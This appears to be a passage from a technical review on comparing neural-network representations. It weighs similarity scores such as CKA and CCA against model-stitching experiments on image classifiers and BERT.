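The KL divergence is small because confident models assign almost no probability to the wrong classes, and differences between tiny probabilities hardly affect it. But the arrangement of the clusters depends on the logarithms of those probabilities, which can differ greatly. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between output distributions, which compares how log-probabilities vary across inputs and classes. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and the layer has $M$ neurons, the dissimilarity of the activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\varepsilon$. For 512 neurons, the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.001. The image classifiers they trained were not close enough for the bound to apply.

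Nielsen and colleagues found a similar reordering in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with the last hidden layer restricted to two neurons. In one training run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their activations were not similar, with a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The experiment doesn't illustrate the theorem, because the models' outputs were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1). Two neurons is also an unusually tight limit, and in a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar activations.

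Reordering the clusters can also make linear stitching fail. In two dimensions, an invertible linear map either keeps the order of directions around a circle or reverses it. It cannot undo other reorderings, so a linearly stitched network would misclassify some classes that both original models classify correctly. This is consistent with the result that the last layer stitches as well as a linear probe on the source, because that result requires at least about as many neurons as classes, while Nielsen and colleagues' construction requires more classes than neurons. Dissimilar last-layer activations are therefore no obstacle to stitching in a typical image classifier with few classes, but they can be in a language model.

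Identifiability at earlier layers is largely an open problem. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider pairs of networks that solve a sufficiently hard task with as few neurons as possible. They prove that if an exact affine map connects the last layers of two such networks, then affine maps also connect all the earlier layers. They also prove that if exact affine maps connect the two networks at two adjacent layers, every ReLU neuron that the task uses in the earlier layer must equal some neuron in the other network, up to a scale factor. They conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little for hard tasks, but this does not follow for CKA, which is sensitive to the remaining scale factors.

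The guarantee about neurons also weakens as networks grow beyond the minimum size. At least $m/d$ of a layer's neurons must match, where $m$ is the smallest number of neurons the task requires in that layer and $d$ is the number the layer has. If a task requires 50 neurons and the layer has 500, the theorem guarantees a match for only 10% of them.

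## Experiments that track similarity while a stitching layer is trained

The proofs don't show how often similarity scores and stitching disagree in networks trained in the ordinary way. In 2021 two groups independently compared the two in many pairs of image classifiers. Csiszárik and colleagues trained about 20,000 stitching layers and recorded how several similarity scores changed as each layer trained. Bansal and colleagues tested which networks can use one another's early layers and compared the results with CKA. The classifiers are small by current standards, and most were trained on the small images in CIFAR-10.

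### How well the two fitting methods work

Csiszárik and colleagues used three convolutional architectures. Tiny-10, a plain ten-layer network, averaged 86.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10. ResNet-20, whose connections let activations skip blocks of layers, reached 91.95%. Inception V1 was trained to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The two networks in a pair had the same architecture but different initial weights, and were trained on the images in a different order. The researchers joined them at the same layer, first with the least-squares map and then with a stitching layer that started from this map and was trained on the task for 30 epochs (passes through the training images).

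They also joined the networks without a stitching layer. The cross-entropy between the joined network's predictions and the receiver's averaged 6.99 for Tiny-10 and 4.69 for ResNet-20. Giving every class the same probability would score 2.30, so on average the joined networks matched the receiver's predictions less well than a uniform guess that ignores the image.

Task loss matching brought ResNet-20 close to its original accuracy everywhere except right after the first convolutional layer, where relative accuracy was still 80%. It also worked on Tiny-10, and the researchers found no pair that failed to stitch when they changed the optimiser or removed batch normalisation, a step that standardises each channel's values. Direct matching did fairly well at most layers of Tiny-10 and in the first two of ResNet-20's three stages, but accuracy collapsed at several other layers. In those cases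 an affine map that preserves accuracy exists, but least squares doesn't find it. A poor result under direct matching therefore doesn't mean that the source lacks the information the receiver uses.

The almost perfect results on CelebA are partly due to imbalance in most of its 40 attributes. Always giving the more common answer is right 80.5% of the time, which is a relative accuracy of 87.63%. The last column of the table corrects for this by showing what share of the receiver's improvement over this baseline the stitched network kept.

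| Source's training data | Fitting method | Lowest relative accuracy at any layer | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | task loss matching | 99.84% | 99% |
| CelebA | direct matching | 98.73% | 90% |
| ImageNet | task loss matching | 97.02% | 76% |
| ImageNet | direct matching | 93.45% | 47% |

Csiszárik and colleagues described the drop for the ImageNet source as only 3%. After the correction, stitching from that source at the last layer loses about a quarter of what the receiver had learned, and stitching at the first layer loses almost nothing. Lenc and Vedaldi had found the same decline with depth when they stitched a network trained on scenes to one trained on ImageNet.

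### Wider networks

Stitching also improved with width when Csiszárik and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-20 with one to four times the usual number of channels. Relative accuracy rose within a range of roughly 0.975 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that CKA between separately trained networks approaches 1 as width increases, and does so at smaller widths in early layers.

CKA and stitched accuracy both rise with network width, which is weak evidence that CKA predicts stitched accuracy. The two trends come from separate experiments, and a wider network also has a larger stitching layer. In the first stage of ResNet-20, quadrupling the width increases the stitching layer from 272 parameters to 4,160. Relative accuracy also varied by only about 2.5 percentage points, so there was little variation for any score to predict.

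### The scores during training

In their central experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues joined two copies of Tiny-10 at the third layer. They initialized the stitching layer $M$ with the least-squares map $M_{\mathrm{LS}}$ and trained it on the task. Over about 5,000 training steps, they compared the mapped activations $AM$ with the receiver's own activations $B$. The cross-entropy fell, within a range of roughly 1.1 to 0.4, so the stitched network was getting better at imitating the receiver. Over the same steps, CKA fell within a range of about 0.94 to 0.87, and $R^2$ fell within a range of about 0.962 to 0.952.

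The $R^2$ in this experiment measures the fit of the current map $M$, and $M_{\mathrm{LS}}$ is by definition the map that maximizes it. Training that starts from $M_{\mathrm{LS}}$ can therefore only lower $R^2$, whatever the training objective, as Csiszárik and colleagues point out. This argument applies only to the training images, which were used to fit the map, and they measured the scores on separate validation images. But the map has only about a thousand parameters, so it should fit both sets about equally well.

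They found the fall in CKA more surprising, but much the same argument applies to it. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space that the columns of $A$ span. Every column of $AM$ lies in that space, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}(AM, B) = \frac{\langle AMM^{\mathsf T}A^{\mathsf T},\; PBB^{\mathsf T}P\rangle}{\|AMM^{\mathsf T}A^{\mathsf T}\|_F\,\|BB^{\mathsf T}\|_F} \;\le\; \frac{\|PBB^{\mathsf T}P\|_F}{\|BB^{\mathsf T}\|_F}$$

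where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The two sides are equal when $AM = PB$, and $PB$ is exactly what the least-squares map produces. The least-squares map therefore has the highest CKA of any linear map, as well as the highest $R^2$. For a convolutional layer this assumes that CKA treats each image position as a separate row, as the least-squares fit does. If CKA treats each whole image as one row, another map may score higher than $M_{\mathrm{LS}}$, and a fall is no longer inevitable.

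The direction of the change is thus uninformative for $R^2$ and possibly for CKA, but its size is more informative. Explained variance fell by about one percentage point while the output improved greatly, so the least-squares map had been making errors that were small in variance but harmful to the task. This is what one would expect if variance is a poor measure of importance to the task. The experiment also shows that the map that best reproduces the receiver's activations is not the best map for the task.

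Tracking similarity while a stitching layer is trained doesn't test whether similarity between two networks predicts how well they stitch. Both networks stay frozen, so their original activations $A$ and $B$ don't change. Scores computed from $A$ and $B$ before stitching, including the best possible regression fit, CKA and all the canonical correlations, therefore stay the same throughout training and can't vary with accuracy. To test for prediction, one has to compare different pairs of networks or layers and see whether the pairs with higher scores stitch better.

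The same experiment also tracked CCA and SVCCA. Invertible linear maps don't change CCA, so an invertible stitching layer has no effect on it. SVCCA fluctuated because its value depends on which principal components are kept, and on average it had no relation to performance.

Another weakness of describing two networks by a score on mapped activations is that many different stitching layers work, and each can give a different CKA for the same two networks. Csiszárik and colleagues trained 50 stitching layers from random starting points and 50 from the least-squares map for the same pair of Tiny-10 networks. Most reached similar accuracy, although some random starts ended in poor solutions. Relative accuracies ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8 at the second layer, compared with a spread of about 0.01 at the fourth. When they averaged pairs of successful stitching matrices, the average worked about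 as well as the originals at most layers. At the first three layers it often did not, so the successful matrices there were not minor variations on one solution. Because training can end in a poor solution, a measured stitching result is a lower bound on what the best affine map could achieve.

### Lowering CKA on purpose

Csiszárik and colleagues then asked how far CKA can fall without any loss of accuracy. They stitched a triple-width ResNet to itself at the first block of its second stage, with the identity map as the starting point. Source and receiver activations are then the same, so CKA and relative accuracy both begin at 1. They trained the stitching layer for two epochs on

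$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{CKA}(AM, A)$$

which rewards it for keeping the predictions right and for making the mapped activations look dissimilar to the originals. CKA dropped below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. As a baseline, they measured CKA between mapped and original activations for ordinary pairs of separately trained networks. The average was 0.922 for ResNets, with a standard deviation of 0.098, and 0.883 for Tiny-10. By this measure, the network resembled a distorted copy of itself less than it would normally resemble a stranger, yet the copy did the job equally well.

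High CKA is therefore not necessary for accuracy. Merging the stitching layer into the end of the source gives a source network that has low CKA with the receiver but needs no separate stitching layer. This does not show how often ordinary training produces such a network, since here an optimiser had to search for one. CKA also predicted stitching correctly in the original comparison, where the network's CKA of 1 with itself implied perfect stitching.

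The opposite failure, high CKA with low accuracy, is easy to construct by rotating the mapped activations. Any rotation leaves CKA unchanged, but most rotations make the activations unusable by the receiving network. Csiszárik and colleagues conclude that CKA is unsuitable as an objective for fitting a stitching layer. This failure is a weaker objection to CKA as a predictor of stitching accuracy, because a trained stitching layer can usually undo a rotation.

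Later work confirmed and extended the result. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived how CKA responds when part of a dataset moves. They copied a set of activations $X$ and shifted some of the points in the copy by a distance $c$ in one direction $v$. Let $S$ be the set of points that stay where they are, and let $\rho$ be their share of the total. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

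$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x \in S}[x]\big\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{d}, \qquad d = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components and $d$ is an effective number of dimensions. One displaced image is enough. Because CKA subtracts the mean, moving a single point has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way, so $\rho$ is one over the number of images. With 10,000 images, an effective dimension of 100 and an image whose activations have typical length, the limit is 0.001.

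Such a shift need not affect the network's predictions. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to $v$, the shift has no effect on that layer's output. A stitching layer can also delete the direction $v$ and recover everything else exactly, so the regression fit from the shifted copy to the original can be close to 1 while CKA is close to 0. Davari and colleagues also developed an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers a network's CKA values with little change in its behaviour.

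### Low-rank, sparse and weighted maps

Limiting the rank of the stitching layer helps show which parts of the receiver's activations matter. Csiszárik and colleagues limited it to 4, 8 or 16 in Tiny-10. For direct matching, the best map of rank $k$ can be computed in closed form by projecting the output of the full least-squares map onto its $k$ largest principal components. For task loss matching, they wrote the matrix as the product of a tall matrix and a wide one with shared dimension $k$, and trained both. The task-trained map gave higher accuracy at a given rank, so they doubt that a component's variance reflects how much information it carries.

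They also added an L1 penalty, and found that task-trained maps tolerate sparsity much better. The table gives examples from Tiny-10.

| Direct matching: share of zero weights | Relative accuracy | Task loss matching: share of zero weights | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 0% | 97.7% |
| 57% | 83.4% | 45% | 96.1% |
| 80% | 63.6% | 84% | 91.7% |
| 97% | 11.6% | 97% | 77.4% |

The lowest accuracy for direct matching is chance level (10%), compared with 86.55% for Tiny-10 itself. Without sparsity, the two methods differ by only three points in this example, but task information matters far more when the map must leave out most connections.

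A third variation kept direct matching but gave more weight to errors where the receiver's activation is high. Csiszárik and colleagues joined Tiny-10 networks just before a ReLU. If the receiver's value is −3 and the map predicts −1, least squares counts an error of 2, but the ReLU turns both values into zero. The weighting improved stitched accuracy significantly over plain least squares. This suggests that regression fit can mislead at such a layer because it counts some variance that the ReLU then removes.

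Csiszárik and colleagues tried four ways of weighting errors using the receiver's gradients, an idea similar to the Jacobian estimate, and found no consistent improvement. Unlike the full Jacobian, however, their method weighted each neuron's error separately, so it could not account for errors in different neurons that cancel or reinforce one another.

### Networks trained in different ways

Bansal and colleagues used only task loss matching and measured the stitching penalty on test images. Like the other group, they first paired each network with a copy trained from a different random initialization. On CIFAR-10, they tested ResNet-18s of three widths, a 164-layer ResNet, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer, and the result was similar when the two networks were trained on separate sets of images.

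They named this property stitching connectivity. A 1×1 convolution can merge into the layer next to it, so every stitched network has the same architecture as the originals. Moving the join one layer at a time turns one network into the other through a series of accurate hybrids. They conjecture that this holds for almost any two networks trained with the same recipe using stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method.

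Networks with different training objectives also stitched well. Self-supervised methods learn from unlabelled images, for example by giving similar activations to two altered versions of the same photograph. Bansal and colleagues used ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with three such methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) as sources for a receiver trained with labels. The stitching penalty was at most about 5 points.

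They also varied the labels. One CIFAR-10 source was trained only to tell animals from objects, and others were trained on data in which 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels were random. In the first half of the network, these sources did as well as the receiver's own layers, except the one trained on entirely random labels. Later layers depended more on the labels.

The remaining experiments joined networks of unequal quality. For a receiver trained on 10,000 images, early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved accuracy. The first few layers from a network trained on 5,000 images did about as well, but its middle layers did much worse. Longer training likewise helped, with a source from epoch 160 improving a receiver from epoch 80. When the networks differed in width, the source improved the receiver only if the source was wider.

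### Comparison with CKA

For several of these pairs, Bansal and colleagues also calculated CKA. The two measures often disagreed.

| Networks compared | CKA | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | varies, can be near 0 | penalty up to 3 points |
| SimCLR and supervised, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to 0.9, depending on layer | penalty up to 3 points |
| More and less training data | can be near 0 | better source improves receiver |
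| Double and quarter width | 0.7 to 0.9 | wider source improves narrower receiver |
| End and midpoint of training | similar | later source improves earlier receiver |

Stitching between the SimCLR network and a supervised one worked in both directions, with penalties in the same range as for two supervised networks. But CKA was lower for this pair than for two supervised networks. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the representations differ only in directions that don't matter for classification.

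They illustrate the idea with a layer that gains 1,000 neurons of random noise. If the original layer has 64 uncorrelated neurons and all neurons, including the noise neurons, have equal variance, CKA between the old and new layers is only 0.25. A stitching layer can give the noise neurons zero weight, so stitched accuracy does not drop, and the regression fit from the new layer to the old one is 1.

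The stitching penalty can show whether a network trained on 25,000 images is better than one trained on 5,000, whereas CKA is symmetric and can show only that they differ. Bansal and colleagues also consider the penalty's units an advantage, because a 3-point penalty is easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes the same criticism of CKA after comparing it with stitching on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet.

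The comparison is a weak test of prediction for two reasons. For training data, CKA was measured between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, but the main stitching experiment used a receiver trained on 10,000. The larger problem is that nearly all the pairs stitch well. Several do so despite low CKA, which shows that low CKA can wrongly suggest that stitching will fail. But with so few failures, the experiments cannot show whether high CKA reliably predicts success. The same is true of Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments with task loss matching. Neither group calculated a correlation between a similarity score and stitched accuracy over a varied set of pairs.

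In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) correlated similarity scores with the accuracy of linear probes instead of stitched networks. They varied the depth of the layer and deleted principal components, then checked whether each score tracked the resulting differences in probe accuracy. CCA and CKA both had weaknesses, and Procrustes distance did consistently well. Probe accuracy can differ from stitched accuracy, so these correlations don't establish whether similarity predicts how well networks can be stitched.

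### Untrained source networks

CKA and stitching gave consistent results in Bansal and colleagues' control experiment with an untrained source network. At early layers, the stitching penalty was low and the CKA similarity between the trained and untrained networks was high.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers one explanation for the high CKA. Early layers change their input relatively little, so two images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in any network, random or not. CKA is high because it compares these patterns of similarity, which match across networks. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, first-layer CKA was 0.99 between two randomised ResNets, but 0.95 between an ImageNet network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10.

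Cui and colleagues propose to correct for this by first subtracting the part of each network's similarity table that the pixels predict. This changed the scores to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. In a larger test, they checked how often the similarity between an ImageNet network and a CIFAR-10 network clearly exceeded that between random networks. In the third and fourth blocks, it always did with corrected CKA but never with ordinary CKA. Beyond the fourth block, neither measure distinguished the trained networks from the random ones.

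The correction is suitable for judging whether two networks have learned similar things, but it may not be suitable for predicting whether they can be stitched. An untrained early layer can preserve most of the information in an image, and an affine map can then make that information usable for a trained receiver. In that case, high CKA correctly predicts that stitching will work, even though the score is high because of the images. A corrected score might wrongly predict failure. This remains a conjecture because Cui and colleagues did not run stitching experiments.

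### Later readings of the two studies

Task loss matching again gave mostly excellent accuracy when Balogh and Jelasity tested it on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers that they trained on CIFAR-10. They dispute that good stitching implies similar representations, because a task-trained stitching layer can reach high accuracy with out-of-distribution activations, which the receiver would not produce on ordinary images. They still accept a failure of task loss matching as evidence that two networks are functionally different. They also argue that direct matching, which Csiszárik and colleagues had presented as the weaker method, is a better measure of similarity.

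Bansal and colleagues' claim that stitching-connected networks have "essentially equivalent internal representations" is therefore stronger than their evidence. Some of their results also concern only one direction, whereas Almudévar and Ortega require stitching to succeed in both. The SimCLR pair on CIFAR-10 meets this standard. The wide and narrow networks do not, because only the wide source improves its receiver. For the self-supervised ImageNet networks, Bansal and colleagues report stitching only into the supervised receiver.

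## Tests of whether similarity scores and stitching identify the same layers

Most of the stitching experiments from 2021 joined two networks at the same layer, and few of these pairs failed. Joining every layer of one network to every layer of another produces many more failures. It also lets researchers check whether the layer in the other network that is most similar to a given layer is also the one that stitches to it best.

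### Stitching between distant layers

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Model Stitching* with 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, all of which reached more than 90% accuracy. Each network had four stages of one or two residual blocks, for a total of 10 to 18 layers. They stitched every block of the source to every block of the receiver for all 256 ordered pairs of architectures. The activation grid shrinks from one stage to the next, so the stitching layer often had to resize it too. To shrink a grid, the layer used a convolution that covered several positions at once. To enlarge one, it copied each value across a square and then applied a 1×1 convolution. Each stitching layer trained on the task for four epochs.

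Hernandez and colleagues expected each source layer to stitch well to one receiver layer, or perhaps to a few neighbours. Instead, a source layer stitched well to almost every receiver layer that came earlier in its network. For layer $i$ of a source with $I$ layers and layer $j$ of a receiver with $J$ layers, accuracy was high whenever

$$\frac{j}{J} \le \frac{i}{I}$$

Accuracy in these cases was close to 90%, nearly as good as the original networks, even when the two layers were far apart. It was lower when the source layer was the earlier one. The same pattern appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which differ enough in length to show that a layer's relative depth matters rather than its number.

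When Hernandez and colleagues replaced one of the two networks with an untrained one, accuracy was low at almost every join, so the stitching layers were not simply learning the task themselves. The exceptions were joins that used only the first few layers of an untrained source or the last few layers of an untrained receiver.

In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched different layers of two ResNet-20s, but only from earlier layers to later ones. Stitching in the other direction, in which distant layers stitch well, would have required enlarging the activation grid, which they thought questionable without additional information.

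A plausible explanation for the asymmetry is that stitching an early source layer to a late receiver layer skips the layers in between, and an affine map cannot reproduce their nonlinear computation. In the other direction, no layers are skipped. The source has already separated the classes, and the receiver only has to preserve that information through to its output. Almudévar and Ortega also found that stitching is often asymmetric, and they attribute this to information loss. In the small ResNets, however, the successful direction is the opposite of what information loss alone would suggest. A late layer has probably lost much of the detail in the image, but little of the information needed to predict the label.

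Hernandez and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that the source network either keeps most of an image's detail through all its layers or discards everything except the class, which is all that the stitching layer has to pass on. The second, which they call the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitching layer produces activations that differ from those the receiver normally gets but still lead to the right answer. Both can be true, because if a late layer has kept only the class, no stitching layer can turn its output into the ordinary activations of an early layer, so a successful stitch has to use unusual ones.

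Hernandez and colleagues tested the hacking hypothesis by measuring the mean squared error between the mapped activations and the receiver's own, both for stitching layers trained on the task and for layers trained to minimise this error. The task-trained layers usually had higher error, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than the researchers had expected, and they drew no conclusion. The layers trained to minimise the error gave low accuracy even after 30 epochs. The researchers suggest that only a few directions matter for the task, and that training a map without task information cannot identify them.

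### Finding a layer's counterpart

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test for similarity scores. If two networks have the same architecture but different random initializations, each layer of the first should be most similar to the layer in the same position in the second. On ten convolutional networks with ten layers each, CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for regression fit and 11.1% for PWCCA.

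Balogh and Jelasity applied this test to stitching. Their ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) had average accuracies of 93.57% and 88.86% on CIFAR-10. They compared the eight residual blocks in each ResNet and the twelve blocks in each transformer. They looked for each block's counterpart in other networks and also checked whether each block was most similar to itself among all the blocks of its own network. Stitching within a network removes or repeats blocks, unless the source and receiver blocks are the same, in which case it only inserts a stitching layer after that block.

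The table shows how often each measure identified the right block. Direct matching appears twice, once for its regression error and once for its stitched accuracy. The first row shows the result of guessing.

| Measure | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, ViT-Ti | Counterpart, ResNet-18 | Counterpart, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
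| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| Regression error | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Direct-matching accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Task-loss-matching accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |

Similarity scores and stitching often disagree about which ResNet block is the best match. CKA finds the counterpart for 96.11% of blocks and task loss matching finds it for 35.28%, so they must disagree for at least 60.8% of blocks. CKA and direct-matching accuracy disagree for at least 30%. Even the two direct-matching measures, which come from the same fitted maps, disagree for at least 26%, so the map with the smallest error often does not give the highest accuracy.

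These disagreements matter less if the goal is only to find two layers that stitch well. The layer with the highest CKA is nearly always the corresponding layer in the other network, and corresponding layers stitch with little drop in performance under task loss matching. In these ResNets, the block with the highest CKA is therefore a safe choice, although many blocks with lower CKA may do just as well.

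No measure was good at finding corresponding layers in the transformers. CKA picked the right layer about a third of the time, and both kinds of stitching were barely better than guessing, so these results give little reason to prefer stitching or any of the scores. The measures may have done poorly because each transformer block adds an update to a running set of values, which can leave neighbouring blocks with very similar activations. But when Kornblith and colleagues compared the 12 sublayers of Transformer encoders, every score did clearly better than chance.

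Regression also did much better here than in 2019, with 92.50% for ResNets compared with 45.4%. The two studies used different networks and measured regression fit differently. Kornblith and colleagues added the regression fits in both directions, while Balogh and Jelasity used the error in one direction, from a map that is the same at every image position. How well regression identifies layers may depend as much on how the fit is measured as on the networks.

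### How a layer can fail to match itself

The perfect scores for matching a block to itself are mostly true by definition, because any set of activations has a CKA of 1 and a regression error of 0 with itself. Task loss matching has no such guarantee, and it picked the right block for only 51 of the 80 ResNet blocks and 29 of the 120 transformer blocks. Balogh and Jelasity consider this the more alarming failure because they regard passing this test as a minimum requirement for any similarity measure. Training on the task must cause the failure, because the stitching layer starts from the direct-matching solution, which passes the test.

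The differences in accuracy between blocks are often tiny, though. Balogh and Jelasity report relative accuracy for all 64 combinations of source and receiver blocks in a ResNet-18, and 23 of them round to 1.00, including every combination with the last block as the source. A few test images can therefore decide which block counts as most similar. The failure shows that accuracy under task loss matching hardly distinguishes between many of the blocks, not that it ranks distant blocks far above the right one.

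The same results confirm the asymmetry that Hernandez and colleagues found. Stitching from the first block to the last gives a relative accuracy of 0.40, and stitching from the last to the first gives 1.00. CKA cannot predict both results because it gives the same score in both directions.

### Detecting unusual activations

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task loss matching joins such different layers by producing out-of-distribution activations, as in the hacking hypothesis. Hernandez and colleagues had been unable to settle this using squared error, so Balogh and Jelasity built a detector of these activations for each receiver block.

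The detector is a neural network that first learns to classify images from the receiver's activations at that block, using the same labels as the receiver. Balogh and Jelasity used a full ResNet-18 or ViT-Ti for this, with small changes to the input. Copies of only the receiver's remaining layers could classify the activations, but those for late blocks were very poor at recognising unusual ones.

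For activations $a$, the detector outputs a score $\ell_c(a)$ for each class $c$, and these scores determine the energy:

$$E(a) = -\log \sum_{c} e^{\ell_c(a)}$$

The energy is low if at least one class score is high. If the highest score is 25 and the rest are much lower, the energy is about −25. If all ten scores are zero, it is −2.3.

Next, Balogh and Jelasity trained the detector for another 20 epochs to give ordinary activations low energy and unusual ones high energy. The ordinary activations $a_{\text{in}}$ came from a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. The unusual ones, $a_{\text{out}}$, came from feeding the receiver images from a collection of 300,000 random pictures. They added this penalty to the classification loss:

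$$0.1\,\Big[\max\big(0,\,E(a_{\text{in}})+25\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\,-7-E(a_{\text{out}})\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term penalises ordinary activations whose energy is above −25, and the second penalises unusual ones whose energy is below −7.

Finally, they ran ordinary CIFAR-10 images through the source and the stitching layer, and compared the energies of the resulting activations with those of the receiver's own. They measured the difference with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has higher energy than a randomly chosen genuine one. At 0.5 the detector does no better than chance, and at 1 it separates the two completely.

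The table shows some of the results for task loss matching within a ResNet-18.

| Source block | Receiver block | Relative accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

Task loss matching produced mostly out-of-distribution activations, and in many cases the detector separated them completely from genuine ones. The main exceptions were early blocks stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. Stitching from block 8 to block 7 gave an AUROC of 0.10, which also indicates a mismatch, because the stitched activations had lower energy than the genuine ones in 90% of comparisons. They led to unusually high class scores, as if they came from exceptionally clear examples of each class.

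Under direct matching, unlike task loss matching, stitched accuracy was high only when the activations were in-distribution, meaning close to the receiver's own. This is what one would expect if a similarity score can predict accuracy better under direct matching than under task loss matching.

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the activations looked unusual only because they had been resized, which is necessary between distant ResNet blocks because their grids differ in size. They ruled this out by training a ResNet in which all the grids were the same size. Task loss matching still joined distant blocks accurately with out-of-distribution activations. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, which needs no resizing, five epochs were enough for distant blocks to stitch well, but Balogh and Jelasity did not run the detector on that network.

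The detector's results are more informative for some pairs of blocks than for others. With a late source and an early receiver, unusual activations are almost inevitable, because an affine map cannot restore image detail that the source has discarded. The results are more surprising when a block is stitched to itself. Training starts from the identity map, which reproduces the receiver's activations perfectly, yet by the end the activations at block 6 are mostly distinguishable from genuine ones. The task loss can probably keep falling as correct predictions become more confident, even as the activations drift from the receiver's own.

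Balogh and Jelasity describe these activations as fooling the receiver, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the activations are unusual. Activations can be unlike anything the receiver normally gets and still contain real information about the class. When block 8 is the source, the network has already nearly finished classifying the image, so the receiver is hardly being fooled if it then gives the right answer.

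Later authors have largely accepted the finding. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites it as a reason to consider direct matching more reliable for analysing representations. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, see problems with both methods. Task loss matching can be too lenient because it can exploit irregularities in how the networks reach their decisions, while direct matching can be too strict because it penalises errors in directions that the receiver's later layers do not use. Their alternative trains the stitching layer so that the activations resemble the receiver's own at the join and at every later hidden layer, so errors that the next few layers remove count for less than errors that persist.

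### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt based the probe-accuracy tests in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* on two requirements. A similarity score should respond to changes that affect a layer's usefulness (sensitivity) and should not respond to other changes (specificity).

They first tested both requirements informally on a 12-layer version of BERT, a 2018 language model. For specificity, they compared copies trained from different random starts. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was less similar to layer 7 of another than to any other layer in its own network, so changing the random start affected the score more than even large changes in depth. CKA did better and could distinguish another copy's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance could do this only for layers four or five apart.

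To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once a measure placed the altered activations further from the originals than the activations of a copy of BERT with a different random start. They also trained a linear probe to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 80% with all components, compared with 50% for guessing. PWCCA detected a change after they had deleted about 55% of the components, when probe accuracy had fallen to 75%. Procrustes distance detected one at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and CKA at 97%, when accuracy was 63%.

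They then turned these checks into a general procedure. Let $S$ be a collection of activation matrices, for instance from every layer of several networks, and let $F(B)$ be the accuracy of a probe trained on matrix $B$. The reference $A$ is the matrix with the highest probe accuracy. For every $B$ in $S$, one calculates the difference in accuracy and the distance according to the score:

$$|F(A) - F(B)| \quad\text{and}\quad d(A, B)$$

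The result is the rank correlation between the two lists. Spearman's $\rho$, for example, is 1 if ranking the matrices by distance from the reference gives the same order as ranking them by difference in probe accuracy.

Across all 12 layers of ten BERT copies, $\rho$ for a probe on question-answering data was 0.88 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.76 for PWCCA. When Ding and colleagues varied the number of deleted components instead, $\rho$ was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.75 for CKA. They recommended Procrustes distance because it was close to the best in both tests. The correlations were much lower on the layers of small ResNets, between 0.36 and 0.51 for both CKA and Procrustes distance.

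### Rank correlations for direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity repeated both tests with image classifiers and added the two direct-matching measures. They used ResNet-18 and ViT-Ti networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. For the sensitivity test, they reduced the rank of the activations in the later blocks step by step to one. For the specificity test, they compared all blocks across networks with different random initializations. The table gives Spearman's $\rho$, with a dash where the correlation was not statistically significant.

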